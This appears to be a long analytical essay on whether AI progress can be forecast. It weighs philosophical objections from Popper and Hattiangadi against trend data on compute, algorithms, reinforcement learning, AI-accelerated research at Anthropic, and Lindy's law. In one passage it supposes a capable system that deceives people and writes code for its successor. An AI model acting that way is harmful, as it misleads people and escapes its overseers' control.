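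Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as a trick word just for having a date in its definition. Suppose some people grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", which means blue before the date and green after. They would define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so to them our word would be the one with a date in it. Goodman concluded that logic alone doesn't favour "green", and that we should prefer it because people have used it in a great many successful predictions.

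Few people worry about blue emeralds, but the same problem arises with less contrived patterns. Suppose a sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 8. If the numbers count the layers in a sheet of paper as it is repeatedly folded in half, the next number is 16. If they are the most pieces that zero, one, two and three straight cuts can make of a cake, the next number is 15. The first four numbers are the same in both cases, so predicting the fifth requires knowing what produced them.

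AI's record has rivals of this kind too. "Each generation of models beats the last" and "each generation beats the last until 2030, and none does after that" fit the evidence equally well. Nobody takes the second seriously, because nobody knows of anything that would stop progress on that date. It would deserve more weight if somebody did. (Different curves through the same data raise the problem again, and they come with better reasons than a date.)

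The rival pattern can also be about the kind of task. Answers in mathematics are easy to check, so another hundred proofs by AI wouldn't help anyone choose between "AI is getting better at hard problems" and "AI is getting better at hard problems whose answers somebody can check". The two claims lead to different predictions about a task such as advising a government, where it may take decades to find out whether the advice was good.

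Two writers on the Swedish site Svensk filosofi disagreed in October 2026 about what the past shows about AI's future. In *Välkommen till singulariteten!* ("Welcome to the Singularity!"), the philosopher Stenseke (2026) noted that many academics have said AI can do X but never Y. AI has since done one Y after another: it beat a champion at the board game Go, solved the protein-folding problem and reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad. Tranvik (2026) answered in *Kunskap är mänskligt!* ("Knowledge Is Human!") that the future doesn't follow laws and that prophecies quickly go out of date. He added that dividing time into three ages, as Stenseke had done with the future of philosophy, is a way of interpreting the past. Stenseke (2026) replied in *Kunskapen kan förbli mänsklig, även i singulariteten* ("Knowledge Can Remain Human, Even in the Singularity") that his speculations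 were obviously speculations, but that a series of milestones supported them. He also said that a claim doesn't become false because the people making it stand to gain money and power.

Stenseke's list is good evidence against claims that AI will never do a task, since people confidently said that about each task on the list and were wrong. It is weaker evidence that AI will soon do the remaining tasks, because the list leaves out everything AI still can't do. Tranvik is right that no law guarantees the trend, but a forecast with a probability attached, like a weather forecast, doesn't need a guarantee.

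### Popper and the wheel

Karl Popper had an actual argument for something close to Tranvik's view. Popper rejected induction altogether (the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* speaks of his "anathema" of it), but this argument would stand even if he had accepted it. It comes from *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, in which he attacked the idea that history obeys laws from which people can predict its course. In outline:

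1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper argued that predicting a discovery requires stating today what people will find out tomorrow, and that anyone who can state it, and has good grounds for believing it, has already made the discovery. He thought this applied to machines as well as scientists, so no calculating machine could predict its own future results.

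The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb made the same argument with a story in *The Black Swan* (2007), in a passage Häggström quotes. A Stone Age thinker must write a report on the future for the tribe's chief planner. A report that leaves out the wheel will "miss pretty much all of the action". But a thinker who can foresee the wheel already knows what it looks like, and so knows how to build one.

Popper's argument applies to AI because progress in AI depends on ideas that researchers haven't had yet. It shows that nobody can predict the *content* of those ideas. The argument would rule out predicting AI progress only if predicting that something will happen required knowing how it will happen.

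That assumption is false. Suppose a thief is trying all 10,000 possible combinations of a safe, at ten seconds each. Nobody watching knows the combination, and anyone who did could open the safe at once, just as anyone who could describe the wheel could build it. The onlookers can still predict that the safe will be open within 28 hours, with an even chance that it will be open within 14.

The safe is an easy case because the right combination is certain to be on the list. Researchers don't have a list, and for some goals there may be nothing to find. Alchemists spent centuries looking for a recipe to turn lead into gold and never found one. So a forecast of this kind needs some reason to think the search can succeed, such as a record of success at nearby problems. Taleb's thinker could have predicted, without imagining a wheel, that people would move heavy stones with far less effort within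 fifty generations, but had no such record and, having only ever seen people drag stones, would have had little reason to predict it.

AI forecasters routinely make predictions about inventions that don't exist yet. Those who badly underestimated AI's chance of winning an olympiad gold medal didn't claim to know how anyone would build the system. Their estimates were wrong, but that doesn't mean nobody could have had grounds for estimating the chance.

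Popper acknowledged this limit. He said that his argument doesn't rule out every kind of social prediction, and that economists can still test their theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions.

### Hattiangadi and Häggström

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosophy professor at Stockholm University, made an argument like Taleb's in a video clip that Häggström, her colleague at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, transcribed in November 2026. She says that scenarios in which AI destroys humanity assume that AI will become smarter than us, and that the case for this happening by 2030 rests on recursive self-improvement, in which machines build machines smarter than themselves. But nobody, she argues, can say exactly what operations a machine would need to perform to build something smarter than us, because people don't know how to do it either. If they did, "they would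 have done that already". She concludes that the premise is purely speculative and that there is no rational basis for concern.

Häggström replies that this argument proves too much. It uses only one fact about smarter-than-human AI, that it doesn't exist yet, so the same reasoning would rule out concern about any other technology that doesn't exist yet. It would even make economists' growth forecasts baseless, since most of the growth they predict comes from new and better technology. He points out that Taleb used the same idea only to urge humility.

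Häggström's main example is nuclear power. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading physicist of the day, acknowledged the huge energy in atomic nuclei but said that anyone who hoped to get power from it was "talking moonshine". The next day the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to warn him about nuclear weapons, which didn't yet exist. Häggström says that on Hattiangadi's reasoning, Rutherford was fully justified and the letter had no rational basis.

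The letter is the weaker half of this example. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following summer physicists knew that it released the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Einstein and Szilard therefore had a fair idea of the operations involved, and Hattiangadi could accept their letter and still say that nobody has the equivalent for superhuman AI. (They did get a detail wrong. They thought a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.)

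Rutherford's case is harder for her. In September 1933 nobody knew a method, and Rutherford, the leading expert, dismissed the possibility for that reason. The key idea came within a day. This refutes the rule that we needn't think about an invention if there is no known method for it. But it is only one case, and people remember it because it ended so strikingly, so we can't infer from it how often an unknown method turns up.

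The Riemann hypothesis is a newer example. Before November 2026, someone could have said, correctly, that nobody knew what steps a machine would need to carry out to prove it, because mathematicians would already have proved it if they had known. That would have given no reason to think a proof was far off.

Hattiangadi could answer that mathematicians had agreed long before on what would count as a proof, whereas nobody has agreed on what would count as a machine smarter than us. This objection is more interesting than the argument in the clip and fits her other work much better. In the seminar abstract *Artificial General Intelligence*, Hattiangadi (2025) objects to the assumption that behaving intelligently is enough to make a machine as intelligent as a human. She expects that the near future will bring "ersatz-AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a machine that mimics intelligent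 behaviour but lacks what makes up human intelligence, above all any capacity for moral action. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a related argument about language. They argue that words get their meaning partly from a speaker's intentions and that language models don't have the right kind of intentions, so their outputs are strictly meaningless, though still useful.

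Together, these claims make a better case than the one in the clip. If intelligence is something other than performance, a chart of performance doesn't measure it, and extending the line won't show when a machine will have it. Forecasters would then have been extending the wrong pattern, which is Goodman's point again.

But the original concern was about performance. An ersatz-AGI that could design weapons, deceive people and write the code for its successor would be dangerous whether or not it meant anything by its words. According to the abstract, people building this machine is "what is most likely to happen in the near future". She is forecasting a technology that doesn't exist yet, without claiming to know exactly how engineers will build it. A description of her research project, the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *Studies of artificial general intelligence*, is more cautious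 than the clip. It leaves open whether the fear of superhuman AI is alarmist or whether it would be naive to ignore it.

### Building things without knowing how they work

Newport, like Hattiangadi, argues from the lack of a known method. In the September 2026 essay *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligent AI and writes, "We have no idea how to create such machines."

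Not knowing what operations would make a machine smarter than us doesn't show that nobody can build one, though it does leave people less sure that the present way of training will get there. The objection would be stronger for most other technologies. An engineer who can't say how a bridge will carry its load can't build the bridge. But modern AI systems learn most of what they do during training, and the people who train them often can't say what operations they have learned. For example, the programmers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, couldn't have named the moves that would beat him, or they could have played at his level themselves. They still had good reason to think it might win, because they had watched it win other games.

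A self-improvement loop would also involve many familiar operations, such as writing code and running experiments. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), AI agents, human researchers, automatic tests and computers could form such a loop, provided that the improvements from each round help produce the next. No single AI would have to rewrite itself. The paper says that AI doing more of the work isn't enough to show that the loop sustains itself, and it regards the version with little human direction as uncertain.

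*Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) discusses a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summarises the finding as an increase of about 70 percent in the rate of progress. Given this result, it is no longer fair to call the idea of machines helping to build better machines "purely speculative". It doesn't follow that they will soon build machines smarter than us, and forecasts of that rest on much thinner evidence.

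Häggström quotes a calculation by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra that extrapolates from past progress without any knowledge of future methods. She reasons that about a year's worth of progress took AI from a modest effect on the pace of research to roughly doubling it. At the new pace, the next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks. The sum 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never exceeds 12, so the pace would become infinite within a year. Cotra calls the inference naive and expects progress to reach a limit on how efficient software can get, though a very distant one. I don't think the calculation's lack of knowledge about future methods is what is wrong with it.

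 The weak point is that it extends a pattern from about one observed doubling, and many other patterns fit a single doubling equally well.

The AI and Humanity Project's *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position between Cotra's and Hattiangadi's. According to its abstract, the most extreme scenarios of runaway improvement are highly improbable, but it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what models can do in ways that matter for safety.

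### Probabilities for methods nobody has thought of

Popper's argument rules out some forecasts about AI. In 2012 nobody could have described the transformer, which researchers invented five years later. It is nearly as hard to predict anything that depends on the details of a future method, such as how much electricity the system will use or whether people will be able to follow its reasoning. People also can't predict outcomes that nobody has thought of. Even a Stone Age thinker who foresaw easier transport would probably not have foreseen the water mill.

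A forecast of a capability is different, because it can include methods that the forecaster is unable to describe:

P(capability) = P(a known method works) + P(no known method works, but a new one does)

Suppose a forecaster gives known methods a 10 percent chance of producing some capability by a certain date. If they fail, she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will find a new method in time. Her total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28 percent, and most of it comes from methods she can't yet describe. Rutherford in effect set the chance of a new method to zero. Hattiangadi's conclusion requires that chance to be close to zero, which doesn't follow merely from not knowing what the method would be.

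Even a low total probability can justify concern. People insure their houses without knowing how a fire would start, and Häggström adds that with superintelligent AI there might be no second attempt after a failure. But the one-in-five estimate needs a basis. A forecaster who can't describe the new method can still ask how many people are looking for it, what resources they have, and whether they will keep them.

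## What drives AI progress, and whether those causes will last

The coin-flip objection assumes that past breakthroughs don't change the chance of the next one. That is almost certainly false for AI, because people searching for the next advance start with the chips, code, experienced staff and investor interest that the last one left them. But breakthroughs also use things up, so they can either raise or lower the chance of another.

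### How one advance affects the next

Reinforcement learning shows how closely one advance can depend on another. A model learns nothing from hard problems if it never solves one, because it gets no reward. Language models therefore had to become good enough at predicting text to solve some hard problems unaided before this training could work. If the transformer had failed, reinforcement learning on reasoning would very probably have failed too.

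Money and skills also carry over from one model to the next. A good model attracts customers and investors, who pay for the chips that train its successor, and engineers who have kept ten thousand chips running together are better prepared to run a hundred thousand. But companies start with the most useful public text, the cheapest electricity and the most promising ideas, so each advance leaves a bit less of these for the next.

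The mathematician George Pólya described a bag in which drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw. The bag starts with one black ball and one white one, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. After ten black balls in a row, the bag holds eleven black and one white, so the chance of another black is 11/12. Laplace's rule gives the same chance of heads for a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads ten times in a row. The two probabilities match for every possible record, so the results alone can't show whether the successes came from a fixed bias or each one made the next more likely.

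If someone takes the added balls out again, the chance of drawing black drops back to one half. A collapse in investment could similarly lower the chance of further AI progress, and nobody could foresee that from a chart of past successes.

Extending the trend is reasonable, and may even be too cautious, as long as advances mostly help one another. If they mostly use up what later advances need, the trend can still hold for decades, but only because people put in more resources every year, and it slows when they can't. Both kinds of history can produce the same straight line. A forecaster who knows nothing about the causes has to rely on something like Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. For AI, forecasters can examine the causes themselves.

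### Effective compute

Effective compute is the computation ("compute") used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, meaning better methods of building and training models. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the increase from an older model to a newer one as how many times as much computation the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer model. It assumes they would have used the algorithms of their own day, with about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the computation, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute increased fourfold.

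Suppose that each year training computation grows fourfold and algorithms become six times as efficient. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 24-fold a year. If training computation stops growing but algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute still grows sixfold a year.

| | Computation | Efficiency | Effective compute | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
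| Both grow | × 4 | × 6 | × 24 | 4.6 |
| Computation stops growing | × 1 | × 6 | × 6 | 2.6 |
| Computation stops growing, and efficiency gains shrink | × 1 | × 3 | × 3 | 1.6 |

The last column is the most useful because each doubling of effective compute tends to produce a roughly similar gain on broad measures. A model with 24 times the effective compute isn't 24 times as capable, so going from 24-fold to sixfold growth would cut the pace of progress by a bit under half, rather than by three quarters.

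The sixfold figure in the second row is the most anyone should expect, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and some improvements only help in very large models. If efficiency gains fall to threefold for those reasons, as in the third row, progress would slow severely but continue at about a third of its original pace.

### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is too weak to rule out chance and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

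These figures are for *new* capacity. If sales stopped growing, companies would still add the same amount of capacity each quarter, so the total would keep rising, though by a smaller percentage each time. Companies have also concentrated their chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Rising costs make the clearest case for a slowdown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 machines built between 2019 and 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power needs both doubled every year. The leading machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If cost and power kept doubling every year, the leading machine in 2030 would cost $224 billion and need 9.6 gigawatts. By 2035 it would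 cost about $7 trillion, more than a fifth of what the American economy now produces in a year, so the cost trend will clearly end before then.

Spending on AI is already straining company budgets. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. A company that spends more than its operations bring in has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. It can do so for years if lenders expect AI to be profitable, but its spending then depends on lenders' confidence as well as on revenue from customers.

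But computation could keep growing even if spending stopped rising. In the data from Pilz and colleagues, performance grew about 2.5-fold a year while cost doubled, so a dollar bought roughly a quarter more performance each year. At that rate, with a flat budget, effective compute in the example above would grow about 7.5-fold a year instead of 24-fold. The limits of power and money are therefore good evidence against extending today's growth in computation far into the 2030s, but much weaker evidence that AI will stop improving, and they don't show when a slowdown would begin.

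### Better algorithms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of performance that costs $100 million to reach this year would cost about $17 million next year and less than $3 million the year after.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed figures that make algorithms look even more important. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵. If that figure had grown fourfold each year, it would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷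 after three years, so those Claude models used less than a tenth of the computation the trend implied.

The statement covers most of the year's models, but not necessarily the largest. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable could have used more compute. The figure also covers only the training of each model, and a modest final training run can follow many experiments. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The disclosure is therefore evidence against forecasts that tie progress to ever larger training runs, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have made the same progress with fewer chips.

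Some algorithmic gains also depend on growing computation because they are larger in larger models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example about "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a network works on each piece of text. The design might save 10 percent in a small model but make a very large one four times as efficient. If companies discover it while models are small and then scale up, the whole fourfold gain counts as algorithmic progress, though most of it appeared only because computation grew.

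How much this matters depends on how companies measure efficiency. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the 2026 algorithms appear a little over three times as efficient. To estimate progress without new chips, it is fairer to test the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale. If they match what the 2025 algorithms would achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies measure every few months, before computation has grown much, and that the distortion is therefore small. That is plausible, but only the companies have the data to check it, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

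A more general reason to expect a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) examines how much research it takes to sustain various kinds of progress. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

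This is strong evidence that ideas got harder to find, but it comes from one of the longest-running trends in technology. Moore's law survived for those four decades because the number of researchers grew by about 7 percent a year. Someone who noticed the rising difficulty in 1980 and predicted an early end to the trend would have been wrong by decades. For AI, the finding means that progress needs growing effort, so a forecast depends on where that effort will come from. Companies can hire more people, buy more chips for experiments, and use AI in their research.

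If AI takes over AI research, whether progress speeds up depends on what Davidson calls *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If *r* is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency. A more efficient AI can do more research on the same chips, so research effort would grow faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress would speed up. If *r* is below 1, each new gain would take longer than the last. Bloom and colleagues showed that ideas get harder to find in many fields, but that alone doesn't establish whether *r* for AI research is above or below 1.

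### Data and reinforcement learning

Language models learn to predict the next word in a stage called pretraining, and the supply of text for this stage is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) projected that if trends continued, developers would use up the stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032.

So far, pretraining hasn't shown the slowdown that a shortage of text should cause. Researchers track its progress by a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports an estimate by METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress on measures of what the models can do didn't speed up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. A prediction that scarce text would have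 halted pretraining by now would be wrong, but a projection that runs to 2032 could still come true.

Reinforcement learning needs less human text because the model produces its own attempts at each problem. It does need problems, along with some way to tell a good answer from a bad one. Kaplan's data, as Radar Digital reports them, show how much it can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. This is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that merges many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 149, against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the better pretraining result. (The settings for these tests differed, so small gaps don't mean much.)

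The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known case that these gains would soon become too expensive. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model to compare two ways of improving performance, training longer with reinforcement learning and letting the model reason for longer. He found that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning helped about as much as letting the model reason 100 times as long. In general, the multiple for reinforcement learning was the square of the multiple for reasoning time.

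Ord then combined this with earlier estimates that thinking 1,000 times as long is worth about as much as 100 times the pretraining, which is roughly one step in the GPT series. Reinforcement learning has to grow by the square of the increase in thinking time to give the same gain, so a gain as large as one GPT step would take a millionfold increase. Companies had already made an increase of about that size, and Ord estimated that it had at most doubled the total cost of training, because they started from almost nothing. The next millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by something like a million.

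Ord's arithmetic is sound for a fixed method, and it explains why the early gains took so little compute. But it has been a poor forecast. Models that rely on reinforcement learning have kept improving for more than a year since, and Todd still counts reinforcement learning as a working driver of progress. Anthropic has said that the figure of 10²⁶ operations includes reinforcement learning, so most of its 2026 models can't have improved by using vastly more of it. Ord's calculation left out how quickly researchers would make the method more efficient. It is still a good argument against expecting much from running *today's* reinforcement learning for longer.

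### AI's help with AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, progress helps to cause more progress. For a long time the evidence for such a speedup was mostly anecdotal, and some evidence contradicted it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source programmers down, while more recent ones speed programmers up. METR could no longer measure by how much, partly because some developers declined to take part or held back work that they expected AI to make faster. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

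METR then tried to measure the effect on progress itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

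The public evidence for this is mainly the AECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, so the doubling may not hold across the industry.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Eighty percent of a 0.9 increase is a little over 0.7, which is probably where Buck Shlegeris's figure of 70 percent comes from. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders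 therefore can't check the 80 percent figure and have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what doubling the pace would imply. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) In the effective compute example above, the pace would rise from 4.6 doublings a year to 9.2. If training computation still supplied two of them, algorithms would have to supply 7.2 instead of 2.6, so they would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times.

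Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, then labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because ideas get harder to find, but stresses that the number is very uncertain. It is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, so the agreement is weak evidence.

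Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that labour wouldn't have increased alone. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments too. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment computation^0.45

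Labour would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double progress on its own. If both inputs grow, doubling each is enough. When Tadepalli accounts for the extra chips, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. This is compatible with METR's finding about *training* computation, since experiments are a separate use of chips.

The disagreement matters for extrapolation. If AI's help alone caused most of the acceleration, further acceleration could continue with little new hardware. If a large increase in experiments was also necessary, limits on power and money apply to further acceleration too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so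 METR's finding gives less support for extrapolating the trend.

Even with these caveats, the finding counts against the idea that AI progress has been slowing for lack of ideas or chips. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15 to 1.3 times speed-up this year. New computing capacity has grown much more slowly than in 2023 throughout this period, yet Anthropic's models have improved faster. The weakening of one cause of progress isn't enough to predict a slowdown when another is getting stronger.

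### Whether AI needs a new paradigm

Some sceptics accept that the current approach will keep producing better scores but think it can't lead to an AI with the full range of human abilities. In their view, that will take a new paradigm, a basic method as different from today's as language models are from hand-written rules. This view is compatible with years of further progress.

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, set out one version of this argument in *A Bear Case* (March 2025). Ruthenis argued that language models can handle problems whose solutions resemble something in their training data, and problems closely related to those, but lose track on long tasks that move far from familiar patterns. Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would make the models reliable in some fixed settings but wouldn't carry over to areas where answers are hard to check, and that reports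 of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked.

Ruthenis said what would count against this view. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2025, and by September 2026 AI had saturated even its hardest tier. He did not expect longer reasoning to lead to "math being solved", and wrote that if it did, this might invalidate the rest of his predictions. Mathematics isn't solved, but 722 papers on open problems and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis make it very hard to defend the view that models only work close to known solutions in mathematics. A mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, so it doesn't show that AI can do research entirely alone.

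Later events have not made the claim about areas where answers are hard to check outdated. Neither mathematical results nor METR's estimate can test it, because both concern well-specified tasks. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, points to a different gap, which is that language models don't keep learning as people do. Someone who starts a job knowing little about it can become an expert over several years, but developers usually fix a language model's internal settings after training, before they release it. Byrnes argues that training a model to imitate people gives it their knowledge but not their ability to keep learning, and he doesn't believe that more training of the present kind can supply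 that ability.

One reply is that companies release new models every few months, and each can learn things the previous one didn't. This works for knowledge that many customers need, such as a new programming language, but less well for what an employee learns about one particular workplace. Reinforcement learning lets a model find solutions that no person has shown it, but it also normally stops before release. This lack of learning after release is probably the best remaining reason to think that something important is missing, though it is still an open question whether the gap is fundamental or could be closed with enough resources.

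Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) makes an argument that doesn't depend on who is right about this. AI companies mostly scale up current methods because doing so still works. If it stopped working, they would all move their researchers to the search for a new paradigm at about the same time, which would be a good way to find one if it exists.

The history of neural networks, which include language models, gives this some support. The standard method of training them became popular in 1986, but the results that convinced the rest of the field came only in 2012. Much of that 26-year wait was for faster chips and more data, and a new method today would have both from the start. Most of today's chips could run it, and many of today's engineers could work on it.

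But resources speed up a search only when people have some idea where to look or can test ideas quickly. If the missing ability takes months to observe, as learning on the job might, each experiment could also take months, however many chips a company owns. Companies also raise research money partly on the expectation of progress, so a long stall could shrink their budgets just when they needed the money to continue the search. Alexander's argument makes a permanent halt unlikely, but we can't use it to predict how long a pause would last. Ruthenis guessed in 2025 that the missing insights were few and that finding them would take 5 to 15 years.

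## Forecasts from how long a trend has already run

People can know the causes of AI progress and still disagree about how long it will last. Some forecasters therefore ignore the causes and predict how much longer progress will last only from how long it has already lasted. This method gives definite probabilities, but they depend heavily on a few assumptions.

### Lindy's law

In 1969 J. Richard Gott, who later became an astrophysicist, visited the Berlin Wall as a tourist, when it was eight years old. He had no particular reason for coming that year, so he assumed that he was seeing the Wall at a random point in its life, with a 50 percent chance of being in the middle half. At the start of the middle half, the Wall would have three times its current age left, and at the end a third of its current age. He therefore told a friend that there was a 50 percent chance that it would last between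 two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Gott published the method in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes the story at length before attacking the argument.

The general formula takes one more step. Suppose that a process has lasted *T* years. It will last at least *t* more only if the part already over is at most *T*/(*T* + *t*) of the whole. For someone who arrives at a random point, the chance that at most a given fraction is over equals that fraction. So

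P(at least *t* more years) = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

When *t* equals *T*, the answer is one half. The median remaining life is therefore the present age, which is the usual form of Lindy's law. (The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers from Lindy's, a New York deli.)

Under this formula, the average remaining lifetime is infinite, although people often state the law as "on average, things last as long again". A process has a 1 in 10 chance of lasting at least another nine times its present age, and a 1 in 100 chance of lasting at least another 99 times. The mean is the sum of the chances of surviving each further year, *T*/(*T* + 1) + *T*/(*T* + 2) and so on, which grows without limit. Mandelbrot's version was about the mean. According to *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), the mean can equal the present age only under a different formula, the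 square of this one, which makes the chance of lasting as long again a quarter instead of a half.

Laplace's rule for a run of heads is nearly the same as Gott's formula for how long a process will last. After seven heads, Laplace's rule gives an 8/10 chance that the next two flips are heads too, while Gott's formula gives a seven-year-old process a 7/9 chance of lasting two more years. Ord explains the similarity by noting that a long run of heads is evidence that the coin favoured heads all along, not that it is getting better at landing heads. Similarly, each year a trend continues can justify a longer forecast, even if the trend itself hasn't become more robust.

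A trend's expected future can lengthen with age even if the trend becomes more fragile, as AI progress might if ideas get harder to find. If the yearly risk of ending grows in proportion to the trend's age, and nobody knows how large the risk was to begin with, Ord's results lead in the long run to the squared formula, under which the expected future still lengthens, but more slowly. If the risk grows exponentially, as it does for people in later life, the expected future no longer lengthens with age.

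### Scott Alexander's 22 percent

Scott Alexander applied Lindy's law to AI in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He asks the reader to imagine knowing nothing about geysers and passing one with a sign that gives the date of its last eruption. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the next hour would be an astonishing coincidence. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour seems likely. Gott's formula puts the chance at about 1 in 880 million in the first case and 6 in 7 in the second.

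Alexander dates the present era of AI, in which companies make models better largely by making them bigger, from 2019. He admits that this date is somewhat arbitrary. The trend was then seven years old, so its median remaining life was another seven years, and the chance that it would end within two was

1 − 7/(7 + 2) = 2/9, or about 22 percent

He doesn't think Lindy's law is the best way to forecast AI. He would rather understand what produces the trend, and he offers the law as a default for people who distrust models of those causes. He challenges anyone who is sure that AI will never reach some frightening level to produce their own model or explain why they don't start from Lindy's law. The challenge is fair, but the default supports him less than it may seem to, because it gives only a 41 percent chance that the trend lasts another ten years.

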